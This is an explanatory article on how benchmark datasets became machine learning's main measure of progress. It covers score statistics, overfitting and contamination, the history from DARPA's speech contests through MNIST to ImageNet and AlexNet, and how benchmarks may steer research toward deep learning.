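# Benchmark datasets in machine learning: how they became the main measure of progress and how they steer which models get built

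## How a benchmark turns a dataset into a measure of progress

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task, a fixed dataset and a metric that researchers use together to compare models. A model is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers can rarely tell which of two models is better by reading them, so they test both on the same task and compare the scores. Since the late 1980s, they have usually compared accuracy on a small number of shared datasets. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark used as the reference point for measuring elevations.

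Critics say that relying on a standard dataset steers the field toward some kinds of models and away from others, narrows what researchers work on, and makes scores misleading once many people have used the same test.

### Split, train, score, rank

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is about the simplest benchmark in wide use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) use it in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* to illustrate the four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset in two portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. The learning problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. Each image has a label, the digit that the dataset's makers recorded as the right answer. The usual version has a training set of 60,000 images, from which a model learns, and a test set of 10,000 other images, on which researchers score it.

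A team trains its model on the 60,000 training images, typically by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, describes the rule in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." The team then runs the finished model on the 10,000 test images and counts how many answers match the recorded labels. The share that match is the model's predictive accuracy, so 9,000 matches give an accuracy of 90%.

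Because training is unrestricted, the same test can compare methods that have nothing else in common. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark, and the best score so far is the state of the art. Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, reprint it as it stood in February 1999. A few of its lines, converted from error rates:

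| Method | Accuracy | Test images wrong (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (a weighted sum of pixels) | 88.0% | about 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (compare with stored examples) | 95.0% | about 500 |
| Two-layer neural network, 300 hidden units | 95.3% | about 470 |
| Support vector machine, degree-4 polynomial | 98.9% | about 110 |
| LeNet-5, a neural network, with distorted training images | 99.2% | about 80 |
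| Boosted LeNet-4, a combination of such networks, with distorted training images | 99.3% | about 70 |

Such a table shows a researcher with a new method which score to beat. If someone plots the top score year by year, the curve rises, and people read it as the field's progress. That reading depends on many researchers using the same test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, include this shared use in their definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community adopts as its common way of comparing methods.

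The choices designers make at each step affect the ranking. Accuracy gives every example equal weight, which makes it misleading when most examples are in one class. If 95 of 100 medical scans show no disease, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 95% but finds nobody who is ill. For such cases, Pavão (2023), in *How to judge a competition*, recommends balanced accuracy, which gives each class the same weight however many examples it has.

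The data also needs to be split carefully. If a dataset has several microscope images from each patient and the organisers split the images at random, the same patients will appear in both the training and test sets, and the score will overstate how well the model handles new patients. Pavão advises splitting by patient instead.

Competitions often divide the data further. While entrants work, a public leaderboard shows their scores on a validation set. The organisers keep back a final test set and reveal scores on it only at the end. Most research benchmarks have no hidden test set, and anyone can download their test data from the internet.

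### Why a score is an estimate

The correct answers for the 10,000 test digits are already known, so a model's score on them matters as an estimate of how often it will be right about new digits, much as a poll estimates an election result. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the average error on the test examples the empirical error, and the average error over the whole population of possible examples the expected error. They give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the empirical error. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

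The original data behind MNIST was unsuitable as a benchmark because the training and test digits came from different populations. According to Hardt and Recht, US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. A model might therefore have scored poorly only because the students wrote differently. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before splitting them again into training and test sets.

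Even with all the conditions in place, a different draw of test images would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that accident. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of test examples. With 10,000 images and 90% accuracy this comes to 0.3 percentage points. About 1.96 standard errors on either side give the conventional 95% confidence interval, here 89.4% to 90.6%. A test of 500 programming tasks on which a model scores 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Two models could sit three points apart on such a test without anyone being able to say which was better.

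The standard error of a benchmark score shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of examples needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. In Miller's worked case, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 questions, with an 80% chance of catching a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. On the same assumptions, a gap of 1 point takes about 8,700 questions, and a gap of 0.1 points takes about 870,000.

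Some of this uncertainty is avoidable, because rival models are normally tested on the same questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, so that questions that are easy for both models, or hard for both, cancel out. The top two entries on the 1999 leaderboard differ by about ten images, or 0.1 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, that gap would have a standard error of 0.12 points, and luck could easily explain it. If the models were tested on the same images, the gap would be convincing if they had about nine in ten of their mistakes in common. The leaderboard gives only the totals, so a reader can't tell whether they did.

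The formula also has limits. It assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true of a reading test with several questions about each passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and discusses a test of tool use with only 20. If a model got all 20 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the model's ability were known exactly.

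*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives separate names to two quantities that are often confused in published results. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov explains benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar questions. The error bars above describe uncertainty about generalized accuracy. If a model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, because the score already covers every question in the set.

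### Four problems that are often confused

A standard error accounts only for chance in which examples were sampled for the test set. Four other problems can make a score misleading about a model, and people often use "overfitting" loosely for several of them.

A model overfits its training data when it learns details of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. For example, a program that stored all 60,000 MNIST training images with their labels, and guessed at any other image, would score 100% on the training set and about 10% on the test set. The test score would correctly reflect how bad the model is, and datasets are split into training and test sets to catch such models.

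Test-set overfitting makes the test score itself misleading. It occurs when repeated use of a test set produces gains that vanish on fresh data of the same kind. This can happen even if no one trains on the test images. Researchers try a change, check the test score and keep the change if the score rose, and some of the changes they keep may have helped only on those particular 10,000 images.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is a particular worry with language models, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the web, where tests are also published. A contaminated model can score too high even the first time anyone tests it. One precaution is to score models on datasets their developers cannot see. NIST announced a programme that does this in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation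 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A benchmark score can be inflated because test examples were in the training data or because developers tuned their models to the test. Fresh test examples of the same kind are a good check for both, since an inflated score should fall. A fall doesn't show which cause was responsible, so someone has to search the training data or reconstruct how developers used the test.

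Fresh examples of the same kind help much less when a benchmark has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure well the ability it is said to measure. A model can score just as well on new data even if the description of what the score measures is wrong. The makers of MNIST scaled and centred every digit, and people can read essentially all of them, while an older set of digits from the US Postal Service includes a fair number that people cannot make out. High accuracy on MNIST is therefore good evidence that a model can read tidy, centred digits, but weaker evidence that it can read handwriting in general.

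The metric can cause the same problem. ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of labelled photographs, has used a rule that counts a prediction as correct if the recorded label is among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could answer miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and be marked correct. Five sensible guesses about a dog in a street would count as an error if they included other breeds of schnauzer but not the miniature.

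They argue more broadly that each wider claim needs its own support. A score on MNIST can support a claim about more digits from the same source if the three sampling conditions hold. A claim about other collections of digits needs evidence that performance carries over, and a claim about handwriting in general needs reasons to think that the images, labels and metric represent that task. Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that no finite dataset can represent something as open-ended as "visual understanding" or "language understanding", although they do not deny that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

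Ranking transfer is the degree to which the order of models on one dataset holds on another. It can be high even when every model's accuracy drops on the second dataset, and the order may be enough for someone who only has to choose between two methods.

### How benchmarks age

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum score, that it no longer separates them. MNIST is saturated, with the best methods reaching about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images.

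Researchers define saturation differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) requires the leading models, by default the top five, to have scores that are statistically alike and close to the highest the test allows. If the scores are alike but well below that maximum, it classes the benchmark as stagnated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the gap between the best model and the median model is less than 5% of the possible range of scores. Taken literally, this second definition would also count a test that every model fails as saturated.

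A benchmark can stay in use after it is saturated, possibly because of path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Once a dataset has years of published scores and software built around it, a researcher who prefers a different dataset has to rerun every rival method on that one before claiming an improvement.

### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

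The argument that benchmarks steer which models get built starts from the fact that a dataset, in practice, determines which problem people solve. Every image in MNIST is a digit, so a model that could also recognise when a scribble is not a digit would score no higher for it, and a team trying to top the leaderboard would have little reason to build one. We can't observe which models the field would have ended up with without such pressures. Researchers can get indirect evidence by comparing periods or fields with different standard datasets, or by training the same competing methods on another dataset to see whether the same ones win.

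Narrowing is about where a whole field puts its effort. Counts of papers can show how many datasets researchers use and how heavily they concentrate on the most popular ones, but not what they would have done otherwise. Surveys and interviews get closer to motives, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

Testing directly whether scores mislead is easier, because researchers can build a new test set the same way as the original and run the old models on it. They can also calculate limits on how far repeated use of a test set could distort a score, check for faulty questions, and use statistics to find what a set of scores has in common.

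The accuracy of a benchmark's scores, the accuracy of its ranking and its influence on a field are separate questions. If repeated use of a test set raised every model's score by two points, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right. A test set that nobody had seen could give accurate scores and still steer a field, if everyone in it were building models for that one task.

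## The historical record: how predictive accuracy became the main measure

For about its first thirty years, artificial intelligence had no agreed way to decide which of two programs was better. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how accuracy on shared data became the agreed measure, using 45 interviews and archives such as the papers of the Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum. Other accounts come from participants, especially the linguist Mark Liberman and Kenneth Church, an early advocate of statistical methods for language.

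### Grants without tests

The US defence research agency DARPA was AI's most important funder. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its computing programmes from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people instead of projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, worth more than $20 million in 2023. It then gave grants of $2 million to $3 million every year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions.

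DARPA's programme managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the research they funded. Koch and Peterson quote a history commissioned by DARPA, in which managers relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees presented their work to each other. The grantees kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the manager.

The researchers couldn't settle their disputes among themselves either, because they disagreed about what a good theory would look like. John McCarthy at Stanford wanted machines to reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky at MIT expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. They and others tested their ideas on toy problems, such as solving puzzles or getting a simulated robot to stack blocks. Programs that worked on these rarely worked on larger problems, because the number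 of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Researchers could easily claim to have solved a problem, because without a shared test it was hard to show otherwise. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a cycle in which researchers declared the problems in their last proposal solved and then asked for money to attack something harder. Before Church published a 1988 paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people said that this problem and all the other problems of syntax were solved.

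### Pierce's attack and two funding winters

The best-known critic of this way of working was John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had formed a joint group to coordinate their language research, and in April 1964 that group set up a committee under Pierce (Hutchins 1996). The committee's 1966 report, the ALPAC report, led the US government to stop funding machine translation.

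Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Liberman (2010) quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the scientist who led IBM's speech research. Pierce thought no machine could take general dictation unless it knew a language about as well as a native speaker. Liberman takes this to mean that engineers should stop until the science was ready.

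Pierce also objected to the field's methods. According to the letter, a typical researcher built an elaborate system on a hunch, and the system did very little or failed for obscure reasons. Nobody learned anything definite that the next researcher could use. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," Pierce wrote, and compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

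Liberman says the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, leaving most American groups either out of speech recognition or working on small vocabularies of separately spoken words. According to Koch and Peterson, funders largely lost interest in computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last attempt between 1972 and 1975 to recognise speech with rule-based methods.

IBM carried on with its own money. Its speech group started in early 1972, according to Jelinek (2009), and from the beginning it met Pierce's objection about method by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a metric that a computer could calculate. In the mid-1980s Jelinek began looking for outside partners to share the cost of dictionaries and translated texts, and Liberman thinks some of DARPA's later programme grew out of these efforts.

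AI as a whole went through a separate collapse in the 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. These did well on narrow jobs, such as working out which loans a bank customer could get. But people had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand, and one medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between the disease and the patient's sex. When the promised advances failed to arrive and customers switched to cheap personal computers, start-ups closed and grants became scarce. Researchers call such a period an AI winter.

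### The DARPA speech competitions

Koch and Peterson write that in 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to see quickly what the money was buying. He proposed a contest in which teams would build programs that turned speech into text, and DARPA would compare the programs on recordings the teams had not seen. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

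This arrangement became the Common Task Framework. The statistician David Donoho lists its ingredients in *50 years of data science* (2017): a public training dataset with the right answers attached, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who runs each entry on hidden test data and automatically reports its score. Later benchmarks such as MNIST kept the shared data and the common task but not the hidden test set.

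Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. It had two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon used a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as the audible result of a sequence of hidden steps, roughly the successive sounds in a word. From examples, it learns how likely each step is to follow another and what each step tends to sound like. A recogniser of this general kind then picks the words that give the largest value of

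P(recording | words) × P(words)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that recording. The second is the probability of the words themselves, independent of the recording. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound nearly the same, so the choice between them depends on the second term. In a sentence about dessert, that term is higher for "ice cream", so nobody has to write a rule for the case.

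The contest scored systems by the share of words they got right, which people knew was a crude measure. Missing "not" lowered the score as much as missing "the", although only missing "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence. The measure also didn't account for idioms or how often people use a word.

To everyone's surprise, the hidden Markov model narrowly won. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that this could have been a fluke. Wayne invited five more teams the following year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

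They conclude that the contests showed statistical methods to be more effective than rules. The result held in both years, so luck is a poor explanation, although they don't give the scores for either. But the contests compared whole systems built by different teams. Some of the gap may have come from the engineers' skill or effort, and a single figure for words correct can't separate those from the effect of the method.

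The date probably mattered as well. If DARPA had held the same contest in 1975, rule-based systems might have won. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but John Makhoul, a lead scientist on BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too slow and digital data too scarce to train the models properly.

### Why funders and researchers accepted the scheme

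DARPA needed the scheme first of all to answer Pierce, by convincing sceptics that a new speech programme would not fall for the "glamour" and "deceit" named in his 1969 letter. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) says that no other sort of speech and language programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. According to Liberman, the scheme also helped in the longer term, because scores rose a little each year and managers could use that record to justify steady funding for decades, even before the technology had a successful product.

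Many researchers disliked it at first, and some said they felt as if they were back in kindergarten, but money was so scarce that they had little choice. They also found unexpected advantages. A small group could join without paying to collect its own recordings, and everyone in the field now had a common goal.

Researchers also found the automatic score useful between contests. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, quotes Church's recollection that people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Liberman credits the method with letting a very large number of small improvements add up, until speech recognition and machine translation were good enough for many uses without any major breakthrough. Testing that often can also lead to overfitting if the score comes from the test set.

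A good score could also protect a paper from reviewers who disliked its approach. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to others. In information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents, a paper with good results got high grades whichever school it came from. This appealed to researchers whose approach was out of favour, as statistical methods then were.

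### From speech to the rest of machine learning

DARPA went on to use the method for text retrieval, summarisation, machine translation and other language tasks. Researchers then adopted it even where no funder required it. Church and Liberman (2021) report in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the field's main conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Church and Hestness say that evaluation sections went from unusual to standard over about the same years.

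The datasets determined what accuracy meant in practice. TIMIT, a speech dataset funded by a 1986 DARPA programme, contains about five hours of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already split into training and test sets. The speakers were mostly Texas Instruments employees, and about 70% were men and 92% were white. A speech recogniser could therefore score well on TIMIT while making many more mistakes with speakers from groups the dataset barely included.

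Machine learning, then a smaller field separate from speech research, began sharing data in a different way. In 1987, David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), put the datasets he was collecting for experiments online, and they grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, remembers that researchers adopted the collection quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks.

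The UCI repository had no prize and no referee. Its most popular dataset, Iris, has measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and the task is to name the species, though few of its users are interested in irises. According to *Datasets*, such collections appeal to researchers partly because they protect them from the suspicion of choosing data to suit their method. Someone who invents test data or picks an obscure dataset may have done so for that reason. In the 1950s, by contrast, Frank Rosenblatt tested the perceptron, an early neural network, on artificial images of the letters E and X, which then seemed a sensible way to study its behaviour under controlled conditions.

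Sources disagree about when MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, first appeared. Koch and Peterson say that Bell Labs researchers introduced it in 1993, but the paper they cite, by Léon Bottou and colleagues, is from 1994. *Datasets* credits a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues with introducing it. The safest reading is that Bell Labs researchers were using the digits by 1994 and that the 1998 paper, which has more than 30,000 citations, made them famous. Either way, MNIST came several years after UCI and the DARPA contests and spread a practice that was already established.

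Conferences began to run their own contests without DARPA or NIST, the standards institute that had prepared the data and acted as referee for DARPA. Companies gradually took over as sponsors. Koch and Peterson give the example of the KDD Cup, attached to a data-mining conference.

The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, had all of Donoho's ingredients. Netflix published about 100 million of its subscribers' film ratings, withheld about three million more, and offered $1 million for better predictions. It used half of the withheld ratings to score entries on a running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner. In total, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

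Like the speech contests, the prize also raised the standing of an existing method, in this case matrix factorisation. It describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations by 1998, but until the Netflix leaderboard it wasn't clear that it did better than the usual approach of looking for similar viewers or films.

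Koch and Peterson say that state-of-the-art results replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary, though not sufficient, criterion for acceptance at the main machine learning venues. They don't date the change or count accepted and rejected papers. Church and Hestness suggest that it came late. They wrote in 2019 that machine learning had only recently become empirical, and that its leading conference, NeurIPS, had been mostly theoretical not many years before.

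### What accuracy displaced

Koch and Peterson's clearest example of a loss is the learning curve, a graph of a model's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. Suppose two methods perform as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 75% |
| 60,000 | 91% | 95% |

A learning curve would show all three rows, and a reader with only a few hundred examples would choose method A. A benchmark table gives only the accuracy after training on the full dataset, so method B ranks first. When reviewers expected learning curves, researchers had a reason to build methods that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson say that accuracy tables have largely replaced the curves. They illustrate this with one example of each and do not count how often papers used either, so the direction of the change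 is more certain than its speed.

Theorists of the time also valued more than accuracy. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" learning. In its standard form, a method must find a rule whose error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any small values of ε and δ that the user chooses. The number of examples and the computing time it needs may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink, so a method that reached the target by brute force would not qualify. Vladimir Vapnik, who moved to Bell Labs in 1990, developed a theory that linked how well a model performs on new data to how simple the model is.

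Langley's journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Koch and Peterson argue that accuracy was the most important measure in the 1990s and 2000s, but not the only one, partly because of such institutions. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose workings people can inspect, were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines followed in the mid-1990s, and other Bayesian models in the 2000s. Each was reasonably competitive on accuracy, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds.

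Benchmarks alone cannot explain why research narrowed to one approach, since machine learning had used them for about two decades and still kept several rival families of models. Koch and Peterson look for the other cause in the large datasets and graphics chips behind the 2012 ImageNet result. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, argues more explicitly that benchmarking and deep learning became dominant together, because large neural networks were unusually good at raising accuracy and hard to judge in any other way.

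Language research seems to have narrowed earlier. Church recalled in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that the people who revived statistical methods in the 1990s had only wanted "a seat at the table", but succeeded so well that they left little room for anything else.

### How well the account holds up

Pattern-recognition researchers used shared tests before DARPA did. By the end of the 1950s, Bill Highleyman at Bell Labs had collected hand-printed characters on which other groups later tried their methods. Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 textbook warned against refining a classifier through repeated tests on the same data, which suggests that the habit was familiar by then. From the 1960s, information retrieval researchers also had shared tasks, which used a common library of documents, a set of test queries and a list of the documents that people judged relevant to each query.

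Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, gives DARPA a more modest role. Evaluation had mattered since research on language processing began, and DARPA made it more important by making it systematic and sustaining it through long programmes. This account fits the evidence better than the view that the practice was invented in 1985. It also means that a field can adopt shared tests, as information retrieval did, without a funding collapse forcing it to.

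Sources also disagree about the order of events. Koch and Peterson say funding collapsed first, which gave DARPA its opportunity. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says instead that AI's poor showing in the 1987 benchmark helped to bring on an AI winter, and that interest and funding declined for 25 years. The article's link for that benchmark leads to Koch and Peterson's own paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

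Some of the confusion comes from treating two winters as one. Funding for speech and translation had largely disappeared by the mid-1970s and returned with Wayne's programme in 1986, before the first contest. The 1987 result therefore can't have caused that winter, and DARPA's spending on language technology grew afterwards. The contests are harder to rule out as a cause of the collapse of expert systems, which Koch and Peterson date to the late 1980s, around the same time. But Minsky and another leading researcher, Roger Schank, were publicly warning about the limits of expert systems by 1984, and the commercial causes of the collapse had nothing to do with speech. A narrow defeat in a contest with two entries may have hurt the reputation of rule-based AI, but Quanta Magazine offers no evidence that it cost the field any money.

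The histories are also not fully independent, because the others all draw on Liberman. Donoho closely follows his version of the DARPA story, and Church's tribute to Wayne summarises Liberman's talks. Koch and Peterson interviewed Liberman and thank him for a detailed history of speech recognition, though they credit the idea to Sears, while he credits it to IBM and then Wayne. Where all four accounts agree, they may be repeating what Liberman, a well-informed witness, said.

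Koch and Peterson's other interviews have a similar limitation. Many leading figures of early AI had died, so Koch and Peterson spoke to people who had trained in those figures' groups. For the 1980s, they interviewed officials who had introduced formal evaluation and scientists behind the methods that won. These people know what DARPA asked for and how researchers reacted, but they are less reliable on whether the contests changed the course of the field. They have reason to remember their own work as decisive, and no one can check what would have happened without it.

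Faster computers and more digital text and speech would have favoured statistical methods with or without a contest. Church and Hestness instead attribute the shift to each generation rebelling against its teachers, so the field swings between data and theory about every twenty years. They also describe a parallel outside AI. In the late 1980s, computer buyers faced a dozen incompatible makes, each advertised with whatever figures its manufacturer preferred. A group that included the engineer John Mashey founded SPEC in 1988 to run the same programs on every machine and publish comparable scores.

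## Historical comparisons: how a standard dataset favours one line of models

The speech contests of the late 1980s helped a neglected method overtake an established one. Critics argue that benchmarks can also keep a leading method ahead, because researchers have good reasons to continue improving it even if a rival would do better with the same amount of work. Most of the evidence comes from comparing periods in the field's history, especially the years before and after 2012, when a neural network won a contest on the ImageNet photographs.

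### How a leading method keeps its lead

The process starts with what researchers get credit for. Koch and Peterson argue that when a paper's importance depends on reaching the state of the art, the safest career choice is to get there with as little effort as possible. In practice, that means making a small change to the current best model. A researcher who starts from a different kind of model may work for years before getting a score worth publishing.

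Every improvement to the leading method also makes it harder to catch. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, points out that an established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and computing infrastructure. Someone with a new approach has to introduce the idea and also rebuild much of that support to get a comparable score. Economists call this pattern increasing returns, meaning that the next person gains more from using a technology as more people use it.

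*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), another ICML paper, describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models and elaborate experiments as signs of serious work. Small groups with a simple idea then struggle to have it taken seriously unless they can also pay for large experiments.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Method A starts with a score of 70 and can never exceed 80. Method B starts at 60 but could reach 95. Each paper on a method closes a tenth of the gap between its current score and its ceiling, so after n papers the scores are

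A = 80 − 10 × 0.9^n

B = 95 − 35 × 0.9^n

If researchers write the same number of papers on each, the scores develop like this:

| Papers on each method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 71.0 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| 10 | 76.5 | 82.8 |

B passes A at the fifth paper. But if every lab works on the leader, the first ten papers all go to A, which reaches 76.5, while B stays at 60. The next paper on A would add only about 0.35 points, but it would set a record. The first paper on B would add 3.5 points and still leave B 13 points behind. Even if all work on A stopped, B would need seven papers to take the lead, and the first six would report scores below A's.

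The labs in this example can reach a deadlock without being foolish or biased, because they can't see the ceilings. In real research, a method that scores ten points below the leader is often just a worse method. Such a deadlock might end as A's shrinking gains give researchers more reason to look elsewhere. A patient funder could also pay for the six losing papers. The deep learning researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that he expected new directions once the field had "run out of steam with the current approach".

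### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet's makers wanted labelled photographs for most of the nouns in English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they collected them. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and looked up each one on image search engines in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the right thing. Several people voted on each picture, and harder categories such as Burmese cats needed more votes than easy ones such as cats. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

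The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories. In 2012, it had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its closest predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 images. ImageNet's categories were also much narrower. PASCAL VOC had one category for dogs, while the 2012 contest had 120 breeds. As in DARPA's contests, the organisers withheld the test labels.

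These are the best results for labelling pictures under ImageNet's five-guess rule, when teams used only the training images provided:

| Year | Team | Main method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed image features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox and CIII | Hand-designed image features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012, second place | University of Tokyo and JST | Hand-designed image features, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
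| 2012, winner | University of Toronto | Neural network (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several neural networks averaged together | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Neural network (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won by 9.8 percentage points. People often give a larger margin because the team also entered a version trained on extra ImageNet images, which had an error of 15.3%. Both margins are too large to be due to chance, since with 100,000 test images the standard error of each score is only a little over 0.1 points. The older approach also appears to have stalled, as the table shows that the runner-up in 2012 did no better than the winner in 2011, though the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds between the two contests.

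According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet was nearly identical in design to LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, while LeNet had about 10,000. AlexNet's creators could train such a large network because they used graphics cards.

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor carries out instructions more or less in sequence and fetches data through a narrow channel, so it spends much of its time waiting. Graphics cards, developed for video games and film effects, do many simple multiplications at once. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task using two processor cores and four graphics cards.

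Other methods could use graphics cards too. The University of Amsterdam team that won the contest's 2011 task of locating objects in pictures trained a support vector machine on a graphics card. But Koch and Peterson say no other family of models gained as much from graphics cards or more data.

ImageNet's size mattered because a network as large as AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable numbers, can easily memorise a small dataset. Programs tested on Caltech 101, an earlier image-labelling benchmark, commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category, while ImageNet provided at least 732. Dotan and Milli (2019) explain in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that deep learning typically needs large datasets, while support vector machines and several other methods can often do better on small ones. If Caltech 101 had remained the standard, a network of AlexNet's size would probably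 have looked like a poor choice.

The contest changed what other teams built almost at once. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used neural networks like AlexNet. That year's contest also added a harder task, finding every object of 200 kinds in a picture. The team that won this task, however, still relied on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to adjust the scores. The following year, a neural network won that task too.

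### From one contest to a monoculture

Koch and Peterson tried to measure how far the change went beyond ImageNet. They took 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, and searched titles, abstracts and topics for keywords linked to five approaches. They then estimated how fast new papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed. Before 2012, several approaches had taken turns being popular. In 2013, the rate for deep learning rose sharply, while the rates for the others stayed roughly flat.

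They conclude that deep learning grew at the expense of other research and that its rivals "effectively faded away". A flat rate supports only a weaker claim. If researchers publish 500 papers a year on a method both before and after the field grows from 5,000 papers to 20,000, the method's share falls from 10% to 2.5% even if nobody abandons it. The figures are consistent with new researchers and new money going to deep learning. They don't show how many people gave up other work, or whether those people would have achieved much by continuing it.

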